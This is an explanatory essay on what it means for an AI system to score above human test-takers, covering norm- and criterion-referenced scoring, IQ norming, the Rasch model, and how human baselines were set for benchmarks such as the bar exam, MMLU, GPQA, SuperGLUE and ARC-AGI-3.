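# What "superhuman" means when an AI scores above the people a test was normed on

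## Two ways to read a test score

People interpret test scores in two ways. A norm-referenced interpretation treats a score as a position within a defined population, such as a percentile. A criterion-referenced interpretation treats it as a measure of what the test-taker can do, regardless of how others scored. When developers and journalists call an AI system "superhuman", put it in the "99th percentile" or credit it with a very high IQ, they are mostly using norm-referenced language, because each phrase compares the system with people.

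Suppose someone answers 54 of 60 problems correctly. A norm-referenced interpretation of that score might be "better than 98% of test-takers", while a criterion-referenced interpretation is "can solve this kind of problem nine times in ten". The 98% depends on who else took the test, and it might drop to 60% if the comparison group were engineers. Harder problems would lower the success rate, even if the test-taker's rank stayed the same. Once a test-taker outscores everyone in the comparison group, their rank can't rise any further, but the range of problems they can solve may keep growing.

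### Glaser's distinction and the pass-mark mistake

The best-known statement of the distinction is a short 1963 paper by the American psychologist Robert Glaser. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, traces the term "criterion-referenced" to a 1962 chapter by Glaser and David Klaus. The two were interested in training people to operate machinery, where a trainee's rank in the class matters much less to an instructor than whether the trainee can do the job. In their example, quoted by Fulcher and Svalberg (2013) in *Limited aspects of reality*, an employer can list the tasks that an apprentice, a journeyman and a master machinist must each be able to perform, and a test can check those tasks without reference to how other machinists did.

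A test's purpose changes how people build it. A test-maker who wants to rank people looks for questions that spread them out, so a question that everybody gets right is useless. That same question may be the most important one on a criterion-referenced test, because everyone should do well if the teaching worked.

Glaser used "criterion" as psychometricians of the time did, to mean a scale of real behaviour that a test was supposed to predict, such as an employee's speed and accuracy at a cash register. Glaser told Glass in 1976 that this was the intended sense. The criterion is the domain of tasks, but many people, including many specialists, have taken it to be the pass mark. That meaning came in through Robert Mager, who told teachers in a 1962 guide to attach a minimum acceptable performance to every objective, such as spelling at least 80% of the words correctly, and through an influential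 1969 paper by James Popham and T. R. Husek that conflated the two ideas. By 1976, four of the five papers at a symposium on criterion-referenced testing were about where to put the cut-off.

Setting a pass mark is a further decision, and an unreliable one. Glass describes an experiment by Andrews and Hecht in which eight judges used two respected methods to set a standard for a 180-question professional exam. One method put minimal competence at 69% correct, the other at 46%. On Glass's rough assumptions about the spread of scores, about 7% of candidates would pass under the stricter standard and 63% under the looser one. The statement that a given candidate can answer 60% of questions of this type doesn't depend on the pass mark.

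The narrower usage survives in *The GRoNC* (Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban, 2025), a set of reporting guidelines for test publishers. It describes criterion-referenced scores as categories, such as no, moderate or severe impairment, separated by cut scores. Timmerman and colleagues say a cut score needs outside support before the categories can show more than rank. In their view, labels for IQ bands fail that condition because nobody has tied the bands to a criterion, so the labels only restate percentiles in words.

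### From raw score to IQ

A norm takes five steps to make. The numbers here are invented, but realistic.

1. Define the population. Take all residents of a country aged 25 to 29.
2. Draw a sample from it. Random sampling would be best, but people refuse and privacy law closes the population registers, so test developers usually recruit to quotas for education, region and so on. Timmerman and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that 400 people or more per population is good enough for important decisions. Take 400.
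3. Give everyone the test under the same conditions and rank the raw scores. Say that 390 people score below 54, four score exactly 54 and six score higher.
4. Convert ranks to percentiles. Counting half of the ties as below, a score of 54 sits at (390 + 2) / 400 = 0.98, the 98th percentile.
5. Convert percentiles to standard scores, meaning distances from the population mean in standard deviations. On the normal curve, 98% of the area lies below the point z = 2.05. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so IQ = 100 + 15 × 2.05 ≈ 131.

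Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary (2019), in *Continuous norming of psychometric tests*, give the usual reason for step 5, the last step: percentiles are not a linear transformation of raw scores, so further arithmetic on them can mislead. Test developers also tend to assume that the underlying ability follows a normal curve, even where the raw scores plainly do not. The bell shape of IQ scores is therefore imposed by step 5 and is not an empirical finding.

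A developer can instead skip the ranking and measure how far a score is from the mean. If the 400 people average 32 correct with a standard deviation of 13, then 54 correct is (54 − 32) / 13 = 1.69 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 125. That is six points lower than the ranking gives for the same performance. The two methods agree only when the raw scores are normally distributed. Timmerman and colleagues add that scores forced into a normal distribution are generally safe only for ordering people. A move from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in ability as a move from 130 to 145.

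Norms also go out of date. Average performance on intelligence tests has risen from one generation to the next (the "Flynn effect"), so the same 54 correct answers give a lower IQ when compared with a newer sample. Some review bodies consider norms outdated after eight years, others after twenty.

### Three populations, and a test-taker outside all of them

It is easy to say "the population" as if a test had only one. Timmerman and colleagues found test manuals and textbooks mixing up three:

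- The target population is everyone to whom the test may be given.
- The reference population is the set of people a score is relative to.
- The normative population is the complete set of people from which the developers drew their sample.

The target population of an intelligence test might be everyone in a country aged 15 to 30, with each person scored only against others of the same age. The developers might still sample people aged 13 to 32, because the extra years make the estimates near 15 and 30 more stable. A 13-year-old would then belong to the normative population but not the target population, and should not be given the test.

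The publisher did not design the test for AI systems. An AI system has no age group or schooling that would place it in the reference population, and the test's developers recruited nothing like it for the norming sample.

It can still be meaningful to compare a test-taker with a population that excludes them, and neuropsychologists routinely do this. To judge whether a brain injury has damaged someone's memory, they would ideally use the patient's own earlier scores. Since those rarely exist, they compare the patient with healthy people of similar age and education, a group that deliberately excludes people with brain injuries. Likewise, it can be true that an AI system's 54 correct answers exceed the scores of 98% of adults aged 25 to 29.

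The analogy is imperfect, though, because the patient is outside the reference population but inside the target population. The publisher intended the test for such people, and a test user can ask the publisher for evidence that it works on them. For an AI system, that evidence is missing unless someone collects it. Counting is enough to rank the AI's raw score against people's scores. But the claim that the AI "has more of the ability than 98% of adults" also requires that the score reflect the same ability in the machine as in people, which counting can't establish.

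### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A percentage correct depends heavily on which problems the test's author chose, even within one narrow skill. Glass gives the example of two questions on a reading test for second-graders, both covering the same objective, recognising words with a vowel followed by "r". 88% of pupils marked the right word for "girl", and 56% did for "firm". A claim such as "can do this kind of problem nine times in ten" is therefore incomplete without the difficulty of the problems.

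The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, handles this by placing test-takers and questions on a single scale. It is the simplest member of a family called item response theory. Each test-taker has a latent ability θ, an unobserved quantity that the model infers from right and wrong answers, and each question (an "item") has a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

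P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When a test-taker's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance is 90% when ability is 2.2 units above difficulty and 10% when it is 2.2 units below. These units are called logits.

If every problem on the 60-problem test has difficulty −0.15, a test-taker with ability 2.05 is 2.2 logits above the problems and should get 90% of them right, which is 54. Someone with ability 0 is 0.15 logits above them and should get about 54% right, or 32 problems. On harder problems, with difficulty 2.05, the stronger test-taker should get 50% right. These predictions are criterion-referenced, and the model can also make them for problems the test-taker has never seen, provided someone has estimated their difficulty. International school surveys such as PISA use models of this family to describe proficiency levels, by finding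 which tasks a pupil at a given point on the scale would probably get right.

The norm-referenced reading also requires the distribution of ability among people. If abilities in the reference population follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then θ = 2.05 is the 98th percentile. The predictions about problems do not depend on this distribution.

Two features of the model matter for anyone applying it to machines. First, its zero point is a convention. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves every probability the same, so a value of θ means nothing until someone says where zero is. Second, the model assumes that questions keep the same order of difficulty for all test-takers. That is often a fair approximation among schoolchildren, but it may be badly wrong for a system that fails questions people find easy.

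### Do criteria rest on hidden norms?

William Angoff, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, argued that most criteria depend on norms, according to *Can criterion referencing work*, a No More Marking post about school exams. Somebody had to decide that a task, at a particular level, was worth testing for, and that decision usually drew on a sense of what people can ordinarily do.

California once introduced an exam to certify that students over 16 were ready to leave high school, and Glass reports that the state set the passing score at the 50th percentile of graduating seniors. Arizona required a reading level of "9.0 grade-equivalent units", which is by definition the median score of ninth-graders in September, though it sounds like a description of how well someone reads.

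A widely used way of setting pass marks in medical schools comes from a 1971 footnote by Angoff. Judges imagine a group of "minimally acceptable" candidates and estimate what proportion of them would answer each question correctly. Chapman (2014), in *Angovian Methods for Standard Setting in Medical Education*, argues that this turns into norm-referencing without anyone noticing. The judges end up guessing how borderline students would perform instead of asking what a doctor must know, so the standard is still set by a group's scores, even though the group is imaginary.

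The argument seems right about where criteria come from, but it is a much weaker objection to using them. However a criterion was chosen, an examiner can usually state it and check it without knowing anyone's rank. Lenhard and colleagues mention a reading test in which a child must read a text aloud within a set time and with no more than a set number of errors, which an examiner can check with a stopwatch and a tally. Similarly, the foot was presumably first based on somebody's foot, but a carpenter can measure a shelf in feet without knowing how long people's feet are. Meadows, Cadwallader and colleagues (2025), in *What do I have to do to get the grade?*, give landing a plane and wiring a kitchen as criteria that are sufficient in themselves, and they point out that everyone in a cohort might meet a criterion, or no one might. This can't happen with a norm, because about half of the reference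 population always falls below its median.

Angoff also thought the two readings were compatible. *Criterion-Referencing, Norm-Referencing, and the SAT* (Angoff, 1974) says that users can reasonably read scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, both ways at once.

A more practical problem with criteria is vague wording. Meadows and colleagues repeat an old example from England's National Curriculum, which required a pupil to "use conventional punctuation". It is unclear how many mistakes are allowed, or whether a pupil who punctuates perfectly but never uses inverted commas qualifies. Adding detail helps until the list of criteria becomes unmanageable. The remedy that fits AI testing best is to define the domain as a large pool of tasks and draw a random sample from it. The uncertainty is then ordinary sampling error. For example, 54 correct out of 60 random draws is compatible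 with a true success rate of about 80% to 95%.

Angoff's point still applies to the words people use to describe such results. "Solves nine in ten problems from this pool" involves no comparison with humans. "Expert-level" sounds just as absolute, but it implies a comparison with a reference population, so anyone who uses the phrase should say which experts they mean and how those experts scored.

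## Which humans the AI is compared with

People who call an AI system "superhuman" may have any of four comparisons in mind. They may mean that it does better than:

- the average person
- the typical expert
- the best individual
- people working together, who can split up a task and check one another's work

The comparisons usually get harder from top to bottom, though five ordinary people pooling their answers may still lose to one excellent person.

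For the best chess programs, it hardly matters which of these a speaker means. A typical serious player is rated about 1500, the best human a little above 2800, and the best programs around 3700. A committee of grandmasters is unlikely to make up a gap of more than 800 points. The choice matters more for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in one match in 1997. Its estimated rating is about 2850, roughly level with the best players of recent years, so it might not be better than the best individual today.

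CheXNet, a 2017 model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, outscored three of the four radiologists its developers compared it with. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, so almost any competent pneumonia detector is better than 99% of people. The result is weak evidence that CheXNet was also better than the typical radiologist, because with only four tested, the share of all radiologists it would beat could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. It was not better than the best individual radiologist, since one of the four outscored it. The test gives no evidence about how it compares with a panel of radiologists, because the four worked separately.

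Writers on AI use "superhuman" for different levels of ability. In *Superhuman?*, Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, calls a system superhuman if it is better than most humans, or even most experts. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) has separate terms for general-purpose AI at the level of the average human and at the level of experts, and it uses "super-human" for systems that work at or beyond expert level on roughly all intellectual tasks. A system could meet either definition and still perform worse than the best people in every field.

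*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets the bar at groups. Its top level, superintelligence, requires a system to beat "expert ensembles" in every family of tasks, with both sides working under the same constraints. For each family, the margin is

m = (average quality of the AI − average quality of the experts) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the difference from task to task and n is the number of tasks. The suggested threshold is m = 2. This is a test of whether the AI is ahead at all, and it says little about how far ahead it is. If the difference varies by 10 points from task to task, an AI with an average lead of one point reaches m = 2 once the testers use 400 tasks.

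All four comparisons also leave out cost, which matters to anyone deciding whether to hand work to a machine. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people mostly find easy. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, average about 64% on a similar set. But o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, which cost about $3,000, while a person can solve one for about $5. The model was therefore about 600 times as expensive.

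### Percentiles in "Levels of AGI"

The best-known attempt to fix the vocabulary comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade systems by how well they perform and, separately, by how wide a range of tasks they can do. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Above a "Level 0" for ordinary software, the performance levels are:

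| Level | Performance required | Examples among narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
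| 5. Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

A September 2025 revision renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso". A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a "Competent AGI" would match the median skilled adult on most of them.

Comparing a system only with skilled adults can greatly change its level. Morris and colleagues say that a system's English writing should be compared only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. By the same principle, CheXNet would be "Competent" because it did better than three of four radiologists, though it would be "Exceptional" among adults in general. Morris and colleagues reserve "Superhuman" for the third of the four comparisons, better than the best individual. They place AlphaFold there because it predicts the structure of proteins better than the world's top scientists. They put Deep Blue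 a level lower, even though it beat the world champion.

Morris and colleagues do not always keep to their rule of comparing a system with people skilled at the task. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but most people can't draw well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to judge claims about AGI, argues more generally that the mapping from percentiles to levels needs to be specified further. Someone applying the levels has to decide who counts as skilled, and for many tasks that decision could move a system up or down by a level or two. Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass.

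*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with a different population, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high-school diploma). These adults would take the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions and access to tools. On each of ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, the system would be scored by the percentage of the sample it outperforms.

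A broad sample is sensible for something like attention, which no profession specializes in. But it makes "99th percentile" a different claim in the 2026 proposal than in the 2023 levels. The difference would be largest on tasks that need training. If one adult in 200 has the training, a system could outperform 99% of adults and still be worse than everyone who does the job. Burnell and colleagues say that a system with their highest profile, the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, would match almost anyone in the sample, but that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

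### GPT-4 and the bar exam

GPT-4's bar exam score is the most thoroughly examined case of a shifting comparison group. OpenAI released the model in March 2023 and reported its results on dozens of exams written for people. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it 298 points out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, and puts that score at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored 213, at about the 10th percentile. Newspapers and law professors widely repeated the 90th-percentile figure.

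The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not document how it calculated GPT-4's. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure fits a chart from the February 2019 sitting of the Illinois bar exam, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. Most law graduates take the exam in July, and many February candidates have already failed it. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters do much worse than first-time candidates. In February 2023, 35% of repeaters passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates.

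Martínez then worked out where the same GPT-4 scores would fall in other groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | ~90th | ~95th | ~69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The abstract gives 48th for those who passed, which matches Martínez's figure for a score of 300.)

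The last two rows are estimates, because nobody publishes the full distribution of first-timers' scores. The calculation for the whole exam goes like this:

1. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the essays to match, so their average total is about 287.6.
2. Martínez inferred the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate. The resulting percentiles imply a value of about 35 points.
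3. GPT-4's 298 is (298 − 287.6) / 35 = 0.30 standard deviations above the mean. On a normal curve, 62% of first-timers score lower.
4. The most common pass mark is 270, which is 0.50 standard deviations below the mean. About 31% of first-timers fail.
5. Removing those who fail leaves 69% of the group. The share of them below GPT-4 is (62 − 31) / 69 = 45%.

GPT-4's answers and score are the same in every row. Its percentile drops from the 62nd to the 45th only because step 5 removes the lowest-scoring people.

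Which row to use depends on the question. First-time takers seem the best match for "does GPT-4 do better on this exam than a new law graduate?", since this group excludes people who have already failed. Those who passed are closer to "lawyers", and Martínez prefers them for comparisons with the profession. But they had just spent months revising, and practising lawyers might well score lower if they sat the exam again without revising. Few questions, if any, seem to call for a comparison with February's candidates.

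The multiple-choice part of the 298 score is more secure than the essay part. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and got 75.6% correct, against 75.7% in the original evaluation. The lawyers who marked the essays for that evaluation compared GPT-4's answers with sample good answers from Maryland, without the official marking guide or the training and blind calibration that official graders go through. Marking errors would matter, because ten points on the total score moves a candidate by about eleven percentile points near the middle of the first-timers' distribution. The multiple-choice result also depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the questions right with a bare instruction to answer the question and 79.5% with worked examples and a tailored prompt, which would move it from the 64th percentile to the 87th among first-timers.

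A criterion-referenced statement survives most of this. A score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark, whoever else took the exam.

### Where benchmark baselines come from

The bar exam has thousands of real candidates, but an AI benchmark usually has no human test-takers until its creators find some. The "human" line on a chart of AI progress can stand for very different things.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, assembled the MMLU test from nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Their figure for "expert-level" accuracy, about 89.8%, is an educated guess, and no group of experts sat the test. Where the questions came from a real exam, they used the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which is around 87% for the American medical licensing exams.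 Where they had no such figure, they guessed. People who use the 89.8% figure tend to forget that it is an estimate. Mollick, for example, writes that experts "apparently score 90% in their fields".

The only people Hendrycks and colleagues tested were Mechanical Turk workers without special training, who scored 34.5%. Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. If the workers guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 13% of the answers.

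The 89.8% figure is a reasonable guide to how a very good exam candidate scores. But it isn't based on a sample, so no one can calculate its margin of error or use it to tell whether a model that scores 91% is better than experts. It also assumes a candidate at the 95th percentile in medicine, law, physics and dozens of other subjects at once, and no such person exists. A model that scores 85% in every subject would fall short of this "expert level" and still know far more across the whole test than any individual.

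Experts have taken GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that people with PhDs wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine, but published expert scores differ. OpenAI gives 70% for experts, compared with 39% for GPT-4 in November 2023 and 92% for GPT-5.2 two years later. The page *GPQA* in the UK government's library of AI tests gives an expert score of 69.7% on Diamond, the hardest 198 questions. *All evaluations*, a list kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives 65% for PhD experts and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. The expert scores could differ because the experts were different or because they answered different questions.

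The five-point gap between the two expert baselines can determine whether a model counts as better than experts. In the UK library's own run in December 2025, GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% on Diamond, just above one baseline and below the other. The standard error was 3.4 points, so the run could not distinguish the model from either baseline. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9% in the same run, well above both. But each baseline is an average, so this score does not show whether the model would outperform the best physicist on physics questions, or three specialists working through the questions together.

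SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks from 2019, has a measured human baseline for every task. By early 2023 the human baseline ranked eighth on the leaderboard, and the best systems were ahead of people on six of the ten tasks. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues examined how the benchmark's creators had obtained the human scores in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a paper on natural-language understanding (NLU). They found that machines answered every question, while on most tasks people answered a random sample of 100. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, that was 3% of the total.

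People scored 89% on those 100 BoolQ questions, and the best system that Declerck and colleagues list scored 92.4%. A score of 89 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 81% to 94%, so the sample is too small to show whether the system was more accurate than people.

The creators also summarised the human answers in different ways. On most tasks they took a majority vote of five workers, but on one, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they averaged individual scores. This choice can affect the human score more than the choice of people does. If each worker is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five is right 94% of the time. In practice people tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain is smaller. Both kinds of score appeared on the leaderboard as "human", although a majority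 vote reflects a simple form of people working together and an average reflects a typical individual.

The workers' effort varied as well. SuperGLUE's creators paid their workers $23.75 an hour, whereas the workers behind ReCoRD, one of the tasks borrowed from other researchers, earned $3.60 an hour. For SQuAD, a separate reading test on which machines had also outscored people, the guideline was five questions in two minutes at $9 an hour, or 24 seconds and six cents per question. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some of the scores. That's plausible, but they also found ambiguous questions and wrong answers in the data, which would lower scores too.

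They concluded that there was no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, and none that people were still better. This seems right for SuperGLUE as it stood. Those models were specialised systems trained for these tasks. Much more capable general models have since replaced them, but the human baselines haven't improved.

In a more recent example, the human score depended heavily on who was recruited. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares language models with people at deciding whether "they" in a sentence refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers who were native English speakers scored 69.0%, and another group of native-speaking crowdworkers, who described themselves as experts in the English language, scored 68.5%. Local students of English, who were not native speakers, scored 80.8%. A model that scored 75% would be above human level compared with either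 group of crowdworkers, but below it compared with the students. The paper attributes the self-described experts' result to the recruitment site's wording, which didn't make clear that "expertise in English language" meant linguistics.

### The best of how many?

Developers sometimes report that a system beat every person tested. How impressive this is depends heavily on how many people they tested.

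Suppose that ability in some population follows a normal curve, and write Φ(x) for the share of people who score below x. The best of n randomly chosen people scores below x only if all n do, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ. The expected score of the best person follows from that:

E(best of n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the height of the normal curve. Here are the results for three sample sizes, together with the chance that a particular AI system would outscore everyone in the sample. The system is 1.5 standard deviations above the population mean, which is better than 93% of people.

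| People tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | The same on the IQ scale | Chance that the AI beats them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 115 | 76% |
| 12 | 1.63 | 124 | 44% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 138 | 0.1% |

The developers could probably announce that their system had beaten every human tested if they tested four people, but almost certainly not if they tested a hundred, even though the system is the same. The sample's average, by contrast, becomes more precise as more people are tested but does not tend to rise.

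The best score in a small sample also varies a lot from sample to sample. One time in sixteen, all four people in a sample of four will be below the population median, and "better than the best human tested" will mean very little. After n people have been tested, the chance that the next person beats the best score so far is 1 in n + 1, whatever the shape of the distribution. That is one in five after four people, and about one in a hundred after a hundred. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest score in their human sample on every faculty, which they call a somewhat stronger test than the 99th percentile, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

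The best score in a small group of experts can equal the best score in a much larger group from the general public. Suppose that experts average 2 standard deviations above the public on some task, and that their scores have half the public's standard deviation. The expected best score among four experts is then 2 + 0.5 × 1.03 ≈ 2.5, about the same as among a hundred members of the public. Studies that recruit experts often have few of them, since experts are expensive. Someone reading "it beat the best human" needs to know who the people were, how many there were, and ideally every individual score. Declerck and colleagues ask benchmark authors to publish individual answers so that others can recalculate the human result with a different summary.

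### What developers report

Many benchmark papers include no human comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, counted 146 papers that present a human baseline and 305 that do not.

Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed existing baselines, also in 2025. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), the review documented pervasive problems: samples that were small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, different sets of questions for people and models, and results without any measure of uncertainty. Wei is also an author of the later paper, so its account of the review is not independent. SuperGLUE's baselines have at least the second problem, different sets of questions for people and models. Romero and colleagues respond to these problems by estimating how the whole world's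 population would do.

A more modest response is to make developers describe their baselines. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting benchmark tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in the documents that AI companies publish alongside new models. In this area, a claim such as "above expert level" can affect whether a company thinks a model is safe to release. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society in writing the standard. Citing Wei's review, they complain that such documents may call a model "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were.

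If a company used a human baseline, STREAM asks it to report:

- who the people were and how the company recruited them
- statistics on how they performed, and any differences between their test and the AI's
- how the company elicited their performance, which would presumably include the time, tools and incentives they had

If there was no human baseline, the company should explain why one would not have been appropriate or feasible, and provide and explain another point of comparison. An alternative comparison is useful for tasks that few people can do or that would be dangerous to have people practise.

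If STREAM's rules had been applied more widely, they would have exposed most of the problems described above. OpenAI would have had to identify the February candidates, and the MMLU line would have carried the label "estimate". But STREAM is designed to cover the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. A company could use a weak human baseline, such as four badly paid volunteers with 24 seconds per question, and still comply fully by disclosing those details.

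## When the test or its answer key runs out

Better recruiting can fix a weak human baseline, but not a test that has become too easy. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam, which left room for higher scores. More recent systems often score within a few points of the maximum, and some have reached it. Scores that high are hard to interpret because the test may have no questions hard enough to show how good the system is, and the answer key may contain mistakes that the system does not make.

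### How a ceiling distorts scores

A ceiling effect is a loss of information when test-takers reach or approach the highest score a test can give. The 60-problem test from the first section shows how it happens. Every problem on it has difficulty −0.15 on the Rasch scale, which gives these expected scores:

| Ability (logits) | Expected score out of 60 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32.2 |
| 2 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 59.1 |
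| 6 | 59.9 |

Neighbouring rows always differ by two logits of ability. That difference amounts to more than 21 problems between the first two rows but less than one between the last two, which is smaller than the chance variation in a single sitting.

Ceilings also pull averages down. Suppose a group's true abilities average 145 on the IQ scale, with a standard deviation of 15, and the test reports nothing above 145. Everyone in the upper half of the group gets 145, while the lower half get their true scores, so the recorded average is about 139. A second group with a true average of 160 and the same standard deviation would have a recorded average of about 144, so the real difference of 15 points would appear as about 5.

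When an AI system and a group of people take the same test, the ceiling usually understates the higher scorer's ability more. If people average 90% and the system gets 99%, nobody can tell from those scores whether, on the harder questions that the test left out, the system would lead by much more than nine points or do no better than people.

### What a perfect score supports

The usual way to estimate ability in the Rasch model is to pick the value of θ that makes the observed answers most probable. For someone who gets every question right, that probability is the product of the chances of getting each one right:

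L(θ) = ∏ 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − bᵢ)))

where bᵢ is the difficulty of question i. Raising θ raises every factor in the product, and no factor ever reaches 1. Whatever ability someone proposes, a slightly higher one would make the perfect score more likely. There is no best estimate, because the estimate runs off to infinity.

When all the questions have the same difficulty b, the ability estimate for r correct answers out of n is θ = b + ln(r / (n − r)). On the 60-problem test, 54 correct gives 2.05, 57 gives 2.79 and 59 gives 3.93. For 60 correct, the formula divides by zero.

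Testing software often prints a number anyway. One common fix is to treat a perfect score as half a question short of perfect, which here gives θ = 4.63. Another is to assume in advance that ability follows the normal curve of the reference population, which gives 2.85. On the IQ scale these are 169 and 143, from the same answer sheet. The 26-point difference comes entirely from the choice of fix. (Extended norms, which assign standard scores above a test's ordinary maximum, have to fill the same gap.)

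A perfect score does support a lower limit. Suppose that a system answers 100 questions, drawn at random from a large pool, and gets them all right. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is p¹⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.970

so the result supports a true success rate above about 97%, with 95% confidence. A system that fails one question in 33 would still get a perfect hundred about one time in twenty. To support a rate above 99.9%, the system would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row. With the six problems of a mathematical olympiad, the limit is only 61%.

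This criterion-referenced statement holds only if the questions are drawn at random and the system's mistakes on them are independent. It also applies only to the pool the questions came from, so correctly answering a hundred addition questions is no evidence that the system can do calculus.

### The 100% on ARC-AGI-3

Most tests have a ceiling because the questions run out. ARC-AGI-3 has another one in its scoring rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released this successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduces it, describes a score based on how many actions a system needs compared with people:

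1. For each level of a game, rank the people who completed it by the number of actions they took. The baseline h is the median. If the number of people is even, it is the slower of the middle two.
2. If the AI completes the level in a actions, its level score is (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15. If it doesn't complete the level, it gets zero.
3. Average the levels of each game, with the second level counting twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Cap the result at 100%, or lower if the AI did not finish the game.
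4. Average across all the games.

(The formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32. The paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, and *VISTA* (2026), which reports results from the official scorer, has the version above.)

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Credit stops growing once the AI uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and that small bonus can only make up for weaker levels in the same game. A system that matches the baseline on every level therefore scores 100%, the same as one that needs half as many actions on every level.

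An AI can score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 even if it is less efficient than the median human on one level, because it earns a bonus for beating the human baseline on others. In a five-level game, an AI that uses 10% fewer actions than the baseline on the first four levels can use nearly 20% more on the last and still get 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* is therefore not quite right that a score of 100% means the AI was at least as efficient as the median human on every level.

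The "median human" is also a stronger player than the median person who tried the game, because each level's baseline excludes people who failed it. About ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. People completed 145 of their 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%. In one public game only two of 14 players finished, so the baseline for the last level is the slower of those two, who is still the second-best of the 14. Before April 2026 the baseline was the second-best player on every level. ARC Prize switched to the median because one unlucky early choice could spoil a score measured against such a strict standard. At the same time it raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%. Together, the changes added only about half a percentage point to scores.

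When the benchmark came out, no leading model scored more than 0.5%. Within eight months, the best models were at or near the ceiling. ARC Prize's *Results* page now lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on 17 November 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

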